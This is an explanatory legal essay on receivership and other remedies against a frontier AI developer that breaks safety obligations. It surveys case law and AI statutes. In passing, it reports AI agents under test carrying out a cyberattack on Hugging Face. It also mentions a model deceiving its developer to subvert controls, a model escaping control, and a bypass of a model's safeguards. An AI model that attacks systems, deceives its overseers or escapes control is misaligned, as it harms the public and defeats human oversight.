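# Legal authority for placing a non-compliant AI developer under targeted receivership

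## What would it mean to put an AI developer under targeted receivership?

Receivership is a legal remedy in which a judge takes control of property, or a whole organisation, from the people who run it and gives it to a neutral outsider, called a receiver, who runs it under the court's orders. English chancery judges developed the remedy to protect land, and American judges have since used it on mortgaged buildings, fraudulent investment firms and, occasionally, jails. A targeted receivership covers only the functions in which one named organisation has failed. At an AI developer, those might be safety testing or the decision to release a model.

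The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. Recent laws and bills define them mainly by the computing power they use. Some statutes name a receiver as a remedy, which makes a takeover under them legally straightforward. The harder case is a developer that breaks its safety obligations when no AI statute mentions a takeover. The government's options then depend on whether a regulator or a judge is acting, and on what older law either could use.

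### What a receiver does

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American investment markets, asks for receivers often enough to have published a guide for the investors who meet one. Under the procedure in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (2015), a federal judge appoints the receiver after the agency applies. The agency may suggest candidates, but whoever gets the job is an officer of the court and takes instructions from the judge. (One line of the bulletin has the SEC itself appointing receivers. That is loose wording: the SEC can only ask.)

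The judge's order sets the powers of the receiver, who displaces the organisation's managers. The receiver owes a fiduciary duty to the court and to everyone with a stake in the organisation, meaning an obligation to put their interests first, and must account to the court periodically. The receiver's fees generally come out of the organisation's assets once the judge has approved an itemised bill.

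How much of the old management remains depends on the receivership order. In July 2020 a federal judge in Florida appointed a lawyer, Ryan Stumphauzer, as receiver over Par Funding, a small-business lender that the SEC had sued. The judge's amended terms are attached to the Philadelphia Court of Common Pleas' *Order* (2020), which paused local cases involving the company. Under those terms, the judge dismissed the directors, officers, employees, and outside accountants and lawyers, and gave Stumphauzer every power that the officers and directors had held. He could change the locks, open the mail and run the business, and former staff had only the authority he chose to give back.

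Owners fare somewhat better. A receiver holds the company's property as a custodian and does not take title to it, as the law firm Furr Cohen explains in *Receivership*, so shareholders still own their shares. But under an order like the one for Par Funding, they lose any practical say over the business.

A conservator does similar work but is usually appointed by a regulator. In the relevant American statutes, a conservator is an official who takes charge of a firm in order to preserve it. The best-known case dates from September 2008, when the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders. Both boards consented, according to the FHFA. The FHFA's *Questions and Answers on Conservatorship* (2008) explains that the agency's director appointed the agency itself as conservator, and that it immediately took over all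 the powers of directors, officers and shareholders. Shareholders lost their votes but kept their shares, which continued to trade at market prices. The FHFA later handed some authority back. Freddie Mac describes a reconstituted board of between four and thirteen directors, which exercises powers delegated by the conservator.

For an AI developer, "receivership" has its older and broader sense, in which an outsider runs something that is meant to keep running. The term can be confusing because the FHFA's statute uses it to mean liquidation, which a conservator is there to avoid.

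### The orders that usually come first

Judges usually issue an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before considering a receiver. Often the two sides settle before trial, and the court adopts the settlement as its own order, called a consent decree. A company that breaks a consent decree has disobeyed the court, not just breached a contract as it would by breaking an ordinary settlement.

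If a party disobeys a court order, the court can hold it in civil contempt and impose measures to force compliance, typically a fine that grows each day until the party complies. Criminal contempt is separate and is meant to punish.

A contempt finding also changes what the lawyers have to argue about. In the original suit, they may dispute whether a company's testing was unsafe, and experts can disagree about that for months. At the contempt stage, the judge asks whether the company did what the order required. This is a much more familiar task for a court, provided the order was precise. A judge could enforce an order to disconnect a particular set of machines from the internet far more easily than an order to "test responsibly".

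The SEC went through these steps with one company in the 1960s. In June 1965 it won an injunction requiring the company to file annual and semi-annual reports that were up to two years overdue. The court issued a contempt order in August, and the company then filed the reports. In March 1966 the SEC sued again, this time asking for a receiver.

According to *Court Appointed Receiver*, a manual from the British government's Insolvency Service, the appointment of a receiver itself operates as an injunction, and anyone who interferes with the receiver's work commits contempt of court. An engineer who refused to give the receiver passwords would therefore be defying the judge as well as a new boss.

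### The ladder of intervention

Governments and courts have milder tools than receivership, and some harsher ones. Roughly in order of severity:

1. A fine. The company pays and carries on. California's 2026 suit against OpenAI, over a cyberattack by AI agents that the company was testing, asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).
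2. An injunction. The company must change its conduct, but its own managers make the change. The 1965 order to file the missing reports was of this kind.
3. A monitor. An outsider inspects and reports on compliance but does not run anything. The monitor of New York City's jails has filed more than 50 reports, by the count of the Legal Aid Society, which represents the detainees.
4. An official with limited management powers. The outsider can now give instructions within a defined area, and the existing managers keep the rest. An example is the "remediation manager" whom a federal judge chose for the city's Rikers Island jails in January 2026.
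5. A full receiver. The outsider replaces the management altogether, as at Par Funding.
6. Forced sale or dissolution. The owners have to part with the business, or the business ceases to exist in its old form. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, the dominant American oil company of its day.
7. Nationalisation. The state becomes the owner. Britain did this to a failing mortgage bank, Northern Rock, in 2008.

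The biggest jump is from a monitor to an official with management powers. Under a monitor or any milder measure, the company's own people decide how to comply, however closely they are watched, but such an official can make those decisions for them. Only a forced sale or nationalisation changes who owns the company, so even a full receivership is less radical than it may sound.

The Rikers case shows that these labels are not always clear-cut. Law360 reported that the judge had declined to appoint a receiver with "sweeping powers", while the Brennan Center's *What's Next in the Federal Court Takeover of Rikers Island* (2025) treats the remediation manager as a receiver in all but name. Both descriptions seem fair. A targeted receivership likewise gives someone real management power over part of an organisation, and a judge who found the word "receiver" too alarming could use another.

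There are two reasons to go beyond a fine. The first is that some AI developers have enough money to treat most penalties as a cost of doing business. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The second is that a fine leaves the work with the people who have already failed at it. A large enough fine might change their minds if they failed because they did not care, but it probably won't help if they don't know how to do the job or if the rest of the company keeps overruling them.

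### A running example

A court might order a frontier developer to isolate its own systems for testing unreleased models, so that a model under test cannot reach the internet or anyone else's computers. If the company fails to do so, the government could return to court. If the company then gets another chance and fails again, the government could ask the judge to put someone else in charge of testing.

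The hypothetical company is solvent. The government does not ask for control of its sales, finances or other research, and no AI statute that applies to the company mentions a receiver. Such an order is plausible. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California's suit would force OpenAI to secure its testing environments.

The government's request is "targeted" in two senses. It applies to only one company, whereas a licensing rule or a moratorium would also apply to its competitors, and it applies to only one function within that company. A takeover can easily be targeted in the first sense but not the second. The Par Funding order, for example, covered a single group of 19 related entities but took everything they had.

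A receivership can cover a single function. The Brennan Center describes correctional receivers as taking charge of an institution "or some part of it". It counted three active receiverships in August 2025, two of which covered only medical or psychiatric care in California's prisons. The state continued to run the prisons in other respects.

Dividing control of an AI company between a receiver and the board would take some care. A receiver in charge of testing would presumably decide which experiments go ahead, on which machines, with what network access and under whose supervision, while the board would keep control of everything else. But a developer normally tests a model before releasing it, so a receiver who can halt tests can also delay a product, even if the order doesn't mention products. Researchers and computing hardware may also move between testing and training from week to week,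 and the order would have to specify whose instructions they follow. The narrower the receiver's powers, the more of these overlaps there are to manage. A receiver with control of the whole company has fewer of these problems because no other manager has competing authority.

Receivership differs from bankruptcy, in which a company cannot pay its debts and a court supervises either the sale of its assets or an agreement with its creditors. Furr Cohen notes that a bankruptcy trustee takes title to the debtor's property, while a receiver does not. The developer in the example can pay its debts but has not done what it was told to do, which can also be a ground for receivership. *Receivership in Real Estate Transactions* (Ormond, 2021) presents receivership as a remedy for dealing with parties who cannot or will not comply.

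The two overlap in practice. Many receiverships begin with missing money or an unpaid loan, and receivers appointed at the SEC's request spend their time gathering assets for investors. Supervising experiments on an AI model is quite different work.

### Where the power could come from

A judge or an agency would need legal authority to appoint a receiver over the developer. There are three possible sources for that authority.

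A statute written for AI developers could give express authority for receivership by naming the power, in words such as "appointment of a receiver". That would remove most of the difficulty.

A general statute applies to businesses at large, whether or not its drafters considered AI. Examples include California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the chapter on receivers in the California Code of Civil Procedure (2007), which the legislature has since amended. The 2007 text lets a judge appoint a receiver in a list of situations, including disputes between business partners over property they own together, and in any case where another law gives the court that power.

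Equitable power is a court's power to grant remedies other than damages, including injunctions and the appointment of receivers. It comes from the English chancery courts, which devised remedies for cases where money would not put things right. Ormond traces the federal courts' equitable power to Article III of the US Constitution, which established the federal judiciary.

General statutes and equitable power are sometimes hard to separate. In 2001, Gaal, a lawyer at the California Law Revision Commission, recorded an older state rule that allowed receivers wherever judges had appointed them "by the usages of courts of equity". The legislature had written the inherited power into a statute and left judges to look up the tradition themselves.

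The phrase "without specific statutory authority" therefore means something different for a regulator than for a court. A regulator has only the powers that a legislature gave it. The FHFA could take over Fannie Mae on its director's decision because a 2008 act allowed it to. An agency whose statute provides only for fines could not do the same to an AI developer, however badly the developer behaved, because the agency has no source of power older than its statute.

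A court can have the power to appoint a receiver even without a clause about receivers. The SEC's bulletin attributes federal judges' ability to give receivers such broad powers to their "equitable" authority, not to a clause of that kind. A judge who finds no such clause must therefore still decide whether this inherited power covers this company and this kind of failure. An agency with no takeover power of its own can sue, as the SEC does, and ask the judge to appoint a receiver. The government in the running example has done this.

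## What do AI safety laws let a government do to a developer that breaks them?

None of the main AI safety laws includes receivership among its remedies, though one that did would make things easier for the government in the running example. California, New York and Illinois rely on fines, and the European Union's AI Act adds the power to pull a model from the market. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the federal government suspend work on a model, but not run the company that makes it.

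| Law | In force | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Court injunction | Takeover of management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Only in the whistleblower provisions | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 1, 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Not mentioned | No |
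| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 (audits from 2028) | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Not mentioned | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission acts without one | No |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Not enacted | Secretary of Commerce, with the US Attorney General in court | $10 million per violation per day, plus prison for wilful violations | Yes | No |

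### The state laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a company that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about its risks or fails to report a serious incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The clause does not define a violation or count each day separately, so it is unclear how quickly penalties could add up.

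Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

The developer in the running example might not be in breach of SB 53. It would be if its framework promised isolated test systems, but the law leaves most of the framework's content to the company. The Attorney General also could not use the penalty clause to get the original order to isolate those systems. The full text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), provides for injunctions only in the whistleblower provisions, which let safety staff ask a court to stop their employer from retaliating against them. A judge could use those provisions to protect an engineer who reported a poorly isolated test system, but not to make the developer isolate it.

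An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act banned the deployment of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). It also allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the old article and omits both the ban on risky deployment and the injunction clause, although some summaries of the law still list injunctions.

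From January 2027, the new text bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the regulator has no express power to reject it over poor safety work. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a company could skip the filing for a year by paying $365,000 plus any fees it owed.

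The regulator under New York's RAISE Act is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department took possession of Signature Bank in March 2023 under the state's banking law, but the RAISE Act gives it no comparable power over an AI developer.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* copies much of this, including the $1 million and $3 million maximum penalties and the $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of whether the developer complies with its obligations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the audit in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

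An auditor resembles the monitor on the ladder of intervention, except that every large developer must routinely hire its own, whether or not it has done anything wrong. A developer faces a penalty for skipping the audit, but a bad audit leads to a penalty only if the findings show some other violation, such as a breach of the developer's framework.

If the Attorney General in any of these states decides not to act, few others can. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, as Wilson Sonsini notes. California's law does not expressly bar them, but it lets only the Attorney General seek penalties and gives only employees who suffer retaliation a right to sue.

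### The European Union

The European Commission is solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The request is enforceable, because a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover under Article 101 of the EU AI Act. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

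Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding, somewhat like a consent decree but with no judge involved.

None of these powers puts an outsider in charge of the developer. A recall is a product-safety measure and would do little about an unreleased model that escapes during a test. A request to reduce the risk might help more, but the developer's own staff would carry it out.

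### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, is much more ambitious. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on or use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as an autonomous cyberattack, help with biological weapons or a model's escape from its developer's control.

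The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if there was no time. The order would last at most 45 days. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request.

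A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point. A company could therefore face 135 days of suspension before the Secretary had to make a second full finding.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear constitutional challenges. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could then hear the case, and it could overturn the final order only if the order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The suspension would remain in effect in the meantime unless the court paused it.

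A developer that defied an order for a month could be fined $300 million at the maximum rate of $10 million a day, even if this counted as a single continuing violation. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years, which might concern executives more than a fine that the company pays.

The Secretary could limit an order to part of the work, or to certain users or purposes, and could make it depend on whether the company had specified safeguards in place. For example, the Secretary could prohibit tests of a model except on machines with no internet connection, which is close to the court order in the running example.

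The company would still decide whether to build such a system, and its own engineers would build it. If a repair could end the danger, the order would have to describe it. The company could make the repair to get the suspension lifted, but the Secretary could not send someone in to make it. Section 8 contains no power to appoint a manager, instruct staff or spend the company's money.

Outside emergencies, the House bill would also require the largest developers to undergo assessments by licensed outside organisations. Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the US Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce the rules. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. These provisions do not mention a receiver either.

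### Could section 8 still allow a receiver?

If someone violates an emergency order, or is about to, section 8(m)(2) of the bill says the court "shall issue an injunction, restraining order, or other order requiring compliance". The phrase "other order requiring compliance" might allow the court to appoint a receiver.

A government lawyer could argue that "other order" must cover something beyond the two remedies listed before it. If the managers refuse to shut a model down, putting someone else in charge of the servers is one way to secure compliance.

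An old rule of interpretation would support the company. Courts usually read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific items before them, and a receivership takes decisions away from a party, while injunctions and restraining orders tell it what to do. The word "shall" also helps the company, because it would require a judge to grant relief once the government showed an actual or impending violation, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. It would be odd for Congress to provide a remedy as drastic as receivership on so little proof.

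The company's reading seems better. Even if the government won, a receiver enforcing an emergency order could do little, because the order can only suspend or restrict a model. The receiver might control access to the computers but would have no mandate to redesign the testing programme.

The exclusivity clause, section 8(l), is a bigger obstacle. It would make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the President, to limit work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on any other law unless that law expressly referred to section 8, and the developer could sue to block them if they tried. The clause could also cover export controls like those the federal government placed on AI models in June 2026, but only if officials based them in substantial part on such a risk.

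Whether this would rule out a receiver depends on who asks for one, and why. If the US Attorney General sought a receiver on the ground that a company's tests were about to cause a catastrophe, the request would have to fit within section 8, and would probably fail if "other order" does not include receivership. If the complaint was instead that the company kept ignoring its assessment duties, the exclusivity clause would not apply, at least if imminent danger was not a substantial part of the argument. Oddly, the federal government would therefore have the least room to seek a receiver in the most dangerous cases.

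The clause probably does not bind judges directly. It covers any "department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States", and in *Hubbard v. United States* (1995) the Supreme Court held that a federal court was neither a department nor an agency under a law on false statements. It is less clear whether a judge is an "officer". But this may not matter much, because the clause would certainly cover the federal lawyer asking the judge for a receiver.

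The exclusivity clause does not cover state officials, but section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether section 9 applies to existing duties. General laws that do not target AI developers would survive, so California could lose the modest fines in SB 53 but keep the broader laws it has used against OpenAI.

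### Enforcement so far

In the best-known complaint under SB 53, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI broke the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. The group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release (Fortune, 2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no penalty or lawsuit over the release appears to have followed.

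The dispute points to a problem with letting companies write their own rules. They may make vague promises, which are as hard to enforce as vague court orders.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, relied on older and broader law when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the public, and the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53's penalty clause offers neither remedy.

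SB 53 may also be a poor fit for the attack. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. An exception covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bonta might have been able to argue that the exception applied, but it would have been difficult.

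No court has yet tested the allegations. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had already published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

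In remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Bonta blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. That could become an argument for outside management if OpenAI lost the case and then disobeyed the court. But according to published accounts, he has not asked for a receiver.

Other states have sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's suit, filed on June 1, 2026, also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and alleges deceptive practices, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Associated Press counted at least eight states with cases under way by November.

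### What does silence about receivers mean?

A developer facing a request for a receiver would argue that the penalties in the AI safety laws are a complete list. This argument relies on *expressio unius*, the principle that when legislators name some things, they imply that they meant to exclude others.

There is some evidence for this. California's legislators included injunctions in the whistleblower provisions of SB 53 but not in its penalty clause, which suggests the omission was deliberate. New York's legislators removed an injunction clause from their bill. It would also be strange to cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million while leaving a judge free to take away control of the company for the same violation.

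The government would answer that an AI statute does not need to mention a court's inherited powers. It could also cite a clause, nearly identical in all three state laws, under which the laws' duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". SB 53 provides that "only" the Attorney General may sue, but this restricts who can collect the penalty and does not make the penalty the only remedy.

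The government has the better argument under the state laws, because they expressly preserve other remedies and it is hard to infer that legislators meant to exclude them. The question is closest in New York, where an amendment deleted the injunction clause. But the amendment brought the act closer to California's law in several ways, and the deletion may have been part of that. New York's final text also preserves existing remedies.

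A clause that preserves existing remedies does not create new ones, so the government would still have to find the power to appoint a receiver in other law and meet the conditions attached to it. In California, the obvious place to look is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which names a receiver among its remedies.

If a law does not mention receivership, the omission limits New York's new AI office and the European Commission more than it limits a court, because neither has a court's inherited powers.

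## Can a regulator or a president take control without a statute that says so?

A regulator almost certainly cannot take control without a statute. A president has a slightly better argument, because the Constitution gives the office some powers of its own, but the Supreme Court rejected the closest attempt, Harry Truman's 1952 seizure of most of the country's steel mills.

Suppose Congress set up an AI safety regulator, let it issue orders and fines, and told it to "ensure compliance" with its rules. The developer in the running example ignores an order to isolate its test systems. The agency decides that only new management will ensure compliance, and appoints a manager itself.

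### Why "ensure compliance" is not enough

The first obstacle for the agency is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, had tried to dictate how states accounted for the ageing of phone companies' equipment when they set local rates, arguing that the states' methods would frustrate federal policy. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power. So the AI agency could not claim the power to take control merely because the tests were dangerous or its fines had failed.

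An agency's long use of a power may not establish its legal authority. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality had issued rules on environmental reviews since the 1970s, but in 2024 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel concluded that it had never had the authority to make binding ones. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Reconsider Decision Concluding CEQ Lacks Authority* (2025), most of the full court then tried to dismiss that conclusion as unnecessary to the case, so its weight as a precedent is doubtful.

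For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. That might have helped the AI agency, because "ensure compliance" is fairly ambiguous. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute allows. Congress can still give an agency some discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate", but judges decide the limits of that discretion.

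The judge would therefore ask whether "ensure compliance" gives the agency an extra power or states the purpose of its fines and orders. The second reading seems much more likely, because if the phrase covered any measure that might produce compliance, Congress would have had no reason to list fines and orders. The U.S. Supreme Court used the same reasoning about the word "regulate" in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the eight other verbs in the list were "wasted ink" if "regulate" meant as much as the government claimed.

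The last obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency can use a power of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it force a nationwide shift away from coal.

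The AI agency could argue that placing one manager in one department of one company is not a major question. The company would answer that the same reading would let the agency take over any developer it regulates, including some of the most valuable companies in the world. The company's argument is stronger because courts consider the breadth of the power claimed as well as its first use. The major questions doctrine is not fully settled, however. Only three of the six justices in the tariff majority relied on it, and the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The agency would probably lose under either approach, since Congress names takeover powers when it grants them, as it did for the FHFA.

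State courts can read their own statutes more generously, and some defer more to agencies, but a state agency needs a statute too. Any agency can bargain, though, and a company facing large fines might agree to an outside manager as part of a settlement.

### The seizure of the steel mills

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the big steel companies and the United Steelworkers union failed to agree on wages. Federal mediation failed, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. Hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman's reason was that the army could not fight without steel.

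Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, under his direction. A receiver who displaced the managers would have taken more control than Sawyer did. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress did nothing.

Truman did not use any of the procedures that Congress had already set out in three statutes. When Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, it rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize businesses to prevent strikes, and instead let the president ask a court to halt a strike for up to 80 days. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed a seizure, but only if a company had failed to fill a compulsory defence order. The Defense Production Act of 1950 had its own procedure for taking property, which the government's lawyers called too slow for the crisis.

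The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three on June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* held that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure. The president's role as commander in chief did not give him the power either, because taking private property to keep production going at home was a job for lawmakers. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

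Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. Presidential power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
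3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. Power is then at its "lowest ebb", and the president has to show that the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had covered the subject with statutes that Truman did not follow.

An AI developer would argue that its own takeover belongs there too, because Congress has allowed takeovers of banks and some defence suppliers, with conditions attached, and has passed nothing similar for AI safety. The president's lawyers could fairly reply that Congress has never voted down an AI takeover, whereas it did vote down seizures in 1947. That the FRONTIER Act has not passed proves little, although its exclusivity clause would probably settle the matter if it did pass. Even if a court placed the takeover in the twilight zone, the president would still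 need a constitutional power to manage a private company, and Black's opinion makes that very hard to find.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the statute officials have come closest to using against an AI developer. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met executives of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The company had refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. By that Friday he had chosen the label, and the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the act, according to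 the legal news site Lawfare.

The main power in the Defense Production Act, section 101, lets the president make a company accept defence contracts and perform them ahead of its other work. It also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. The law firm Jones Walker describes this allocation power as largely untested since the Korean War.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that how far the Act reaches depends on what the government demands.

 

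The easiest order to justify is one for more of a product the company already sells. An order for a model without its usual restrictions is harder to justify, because the company can say that it does not make one.

Neither power lets the government manage a company. A company that receives a priority order still decides who does the work and how. The government might get closer by ordering a service that is also a safety measure, such as an isolated system for testing the company's models for military use. Even then, the developer's own staff would build the system, and the government would be their customer. The priority power also excludes employment contracts, so it would be a poor way to make a company hire a manager chosen by the government.

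The government's best textual argument is that the power to "allocate" facilities under the Defense Production Act includes the power to control a data centre. But allocating something ordinarily means deciding who gets to use it, and the act's history supports that narrower reading. The 1950 version had a separate title on requisitioning property, which Congress allowed to lapse in 1953. That title would have added little if the allocation power already included taking over a business.

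In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used a different part of the act, its information-gathering power, to make developers report on their most powerful models. Requiring reports gave the government far less control than managing a company would, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so an official would need to check that the relevant power was still in force. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* discusses one such renewal.

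### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 looks more promising at first. After declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, the president may "direct and compel" or prohibit various dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. These dealings include the "use" of the property. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank, a Japanese company, so a government lawyer might argue that the foreign-interest condition is met and that the president can direct how OpenAI uses its computers.

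*Learning Resources* makes this argument much weaker. Trump had used the act to impose tariffs. The Court noted that the act's long list of powers did not include tariffs or duties, that Congress normally grants tariff powers explicitly and with limits, and that no president had used the act to impose tariffs in its first half-century. That list does not include appointing managers either.

The government could distinguish the tariff case. "Direct and compel" is closer to management than "regulate" is to taxation, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone. The Court also declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports. But the act still requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and badly isolated tests at an American company would not meet that requirement. A foreign government's attempt to steal a model might, though that differs from the running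 example.

During the Second World War, a statute older than IEEPA let the government take ownership of enemy-controlled businesses. The government then ran General Aniline & Film, a German-controlled chemical company in the United States, for more than two decades. Congress left that power out of IEEPA and restored only a narrow version in 2001, which covers the property of foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States. It does not cover an American developer with a poor safety record.

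### The June 2026 export controls

The federal government's most drastic action against a frontier developer so far used export law. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic.

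Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to give any foreign person access to them, including foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

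The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon. Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

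Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. For legal authority, Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

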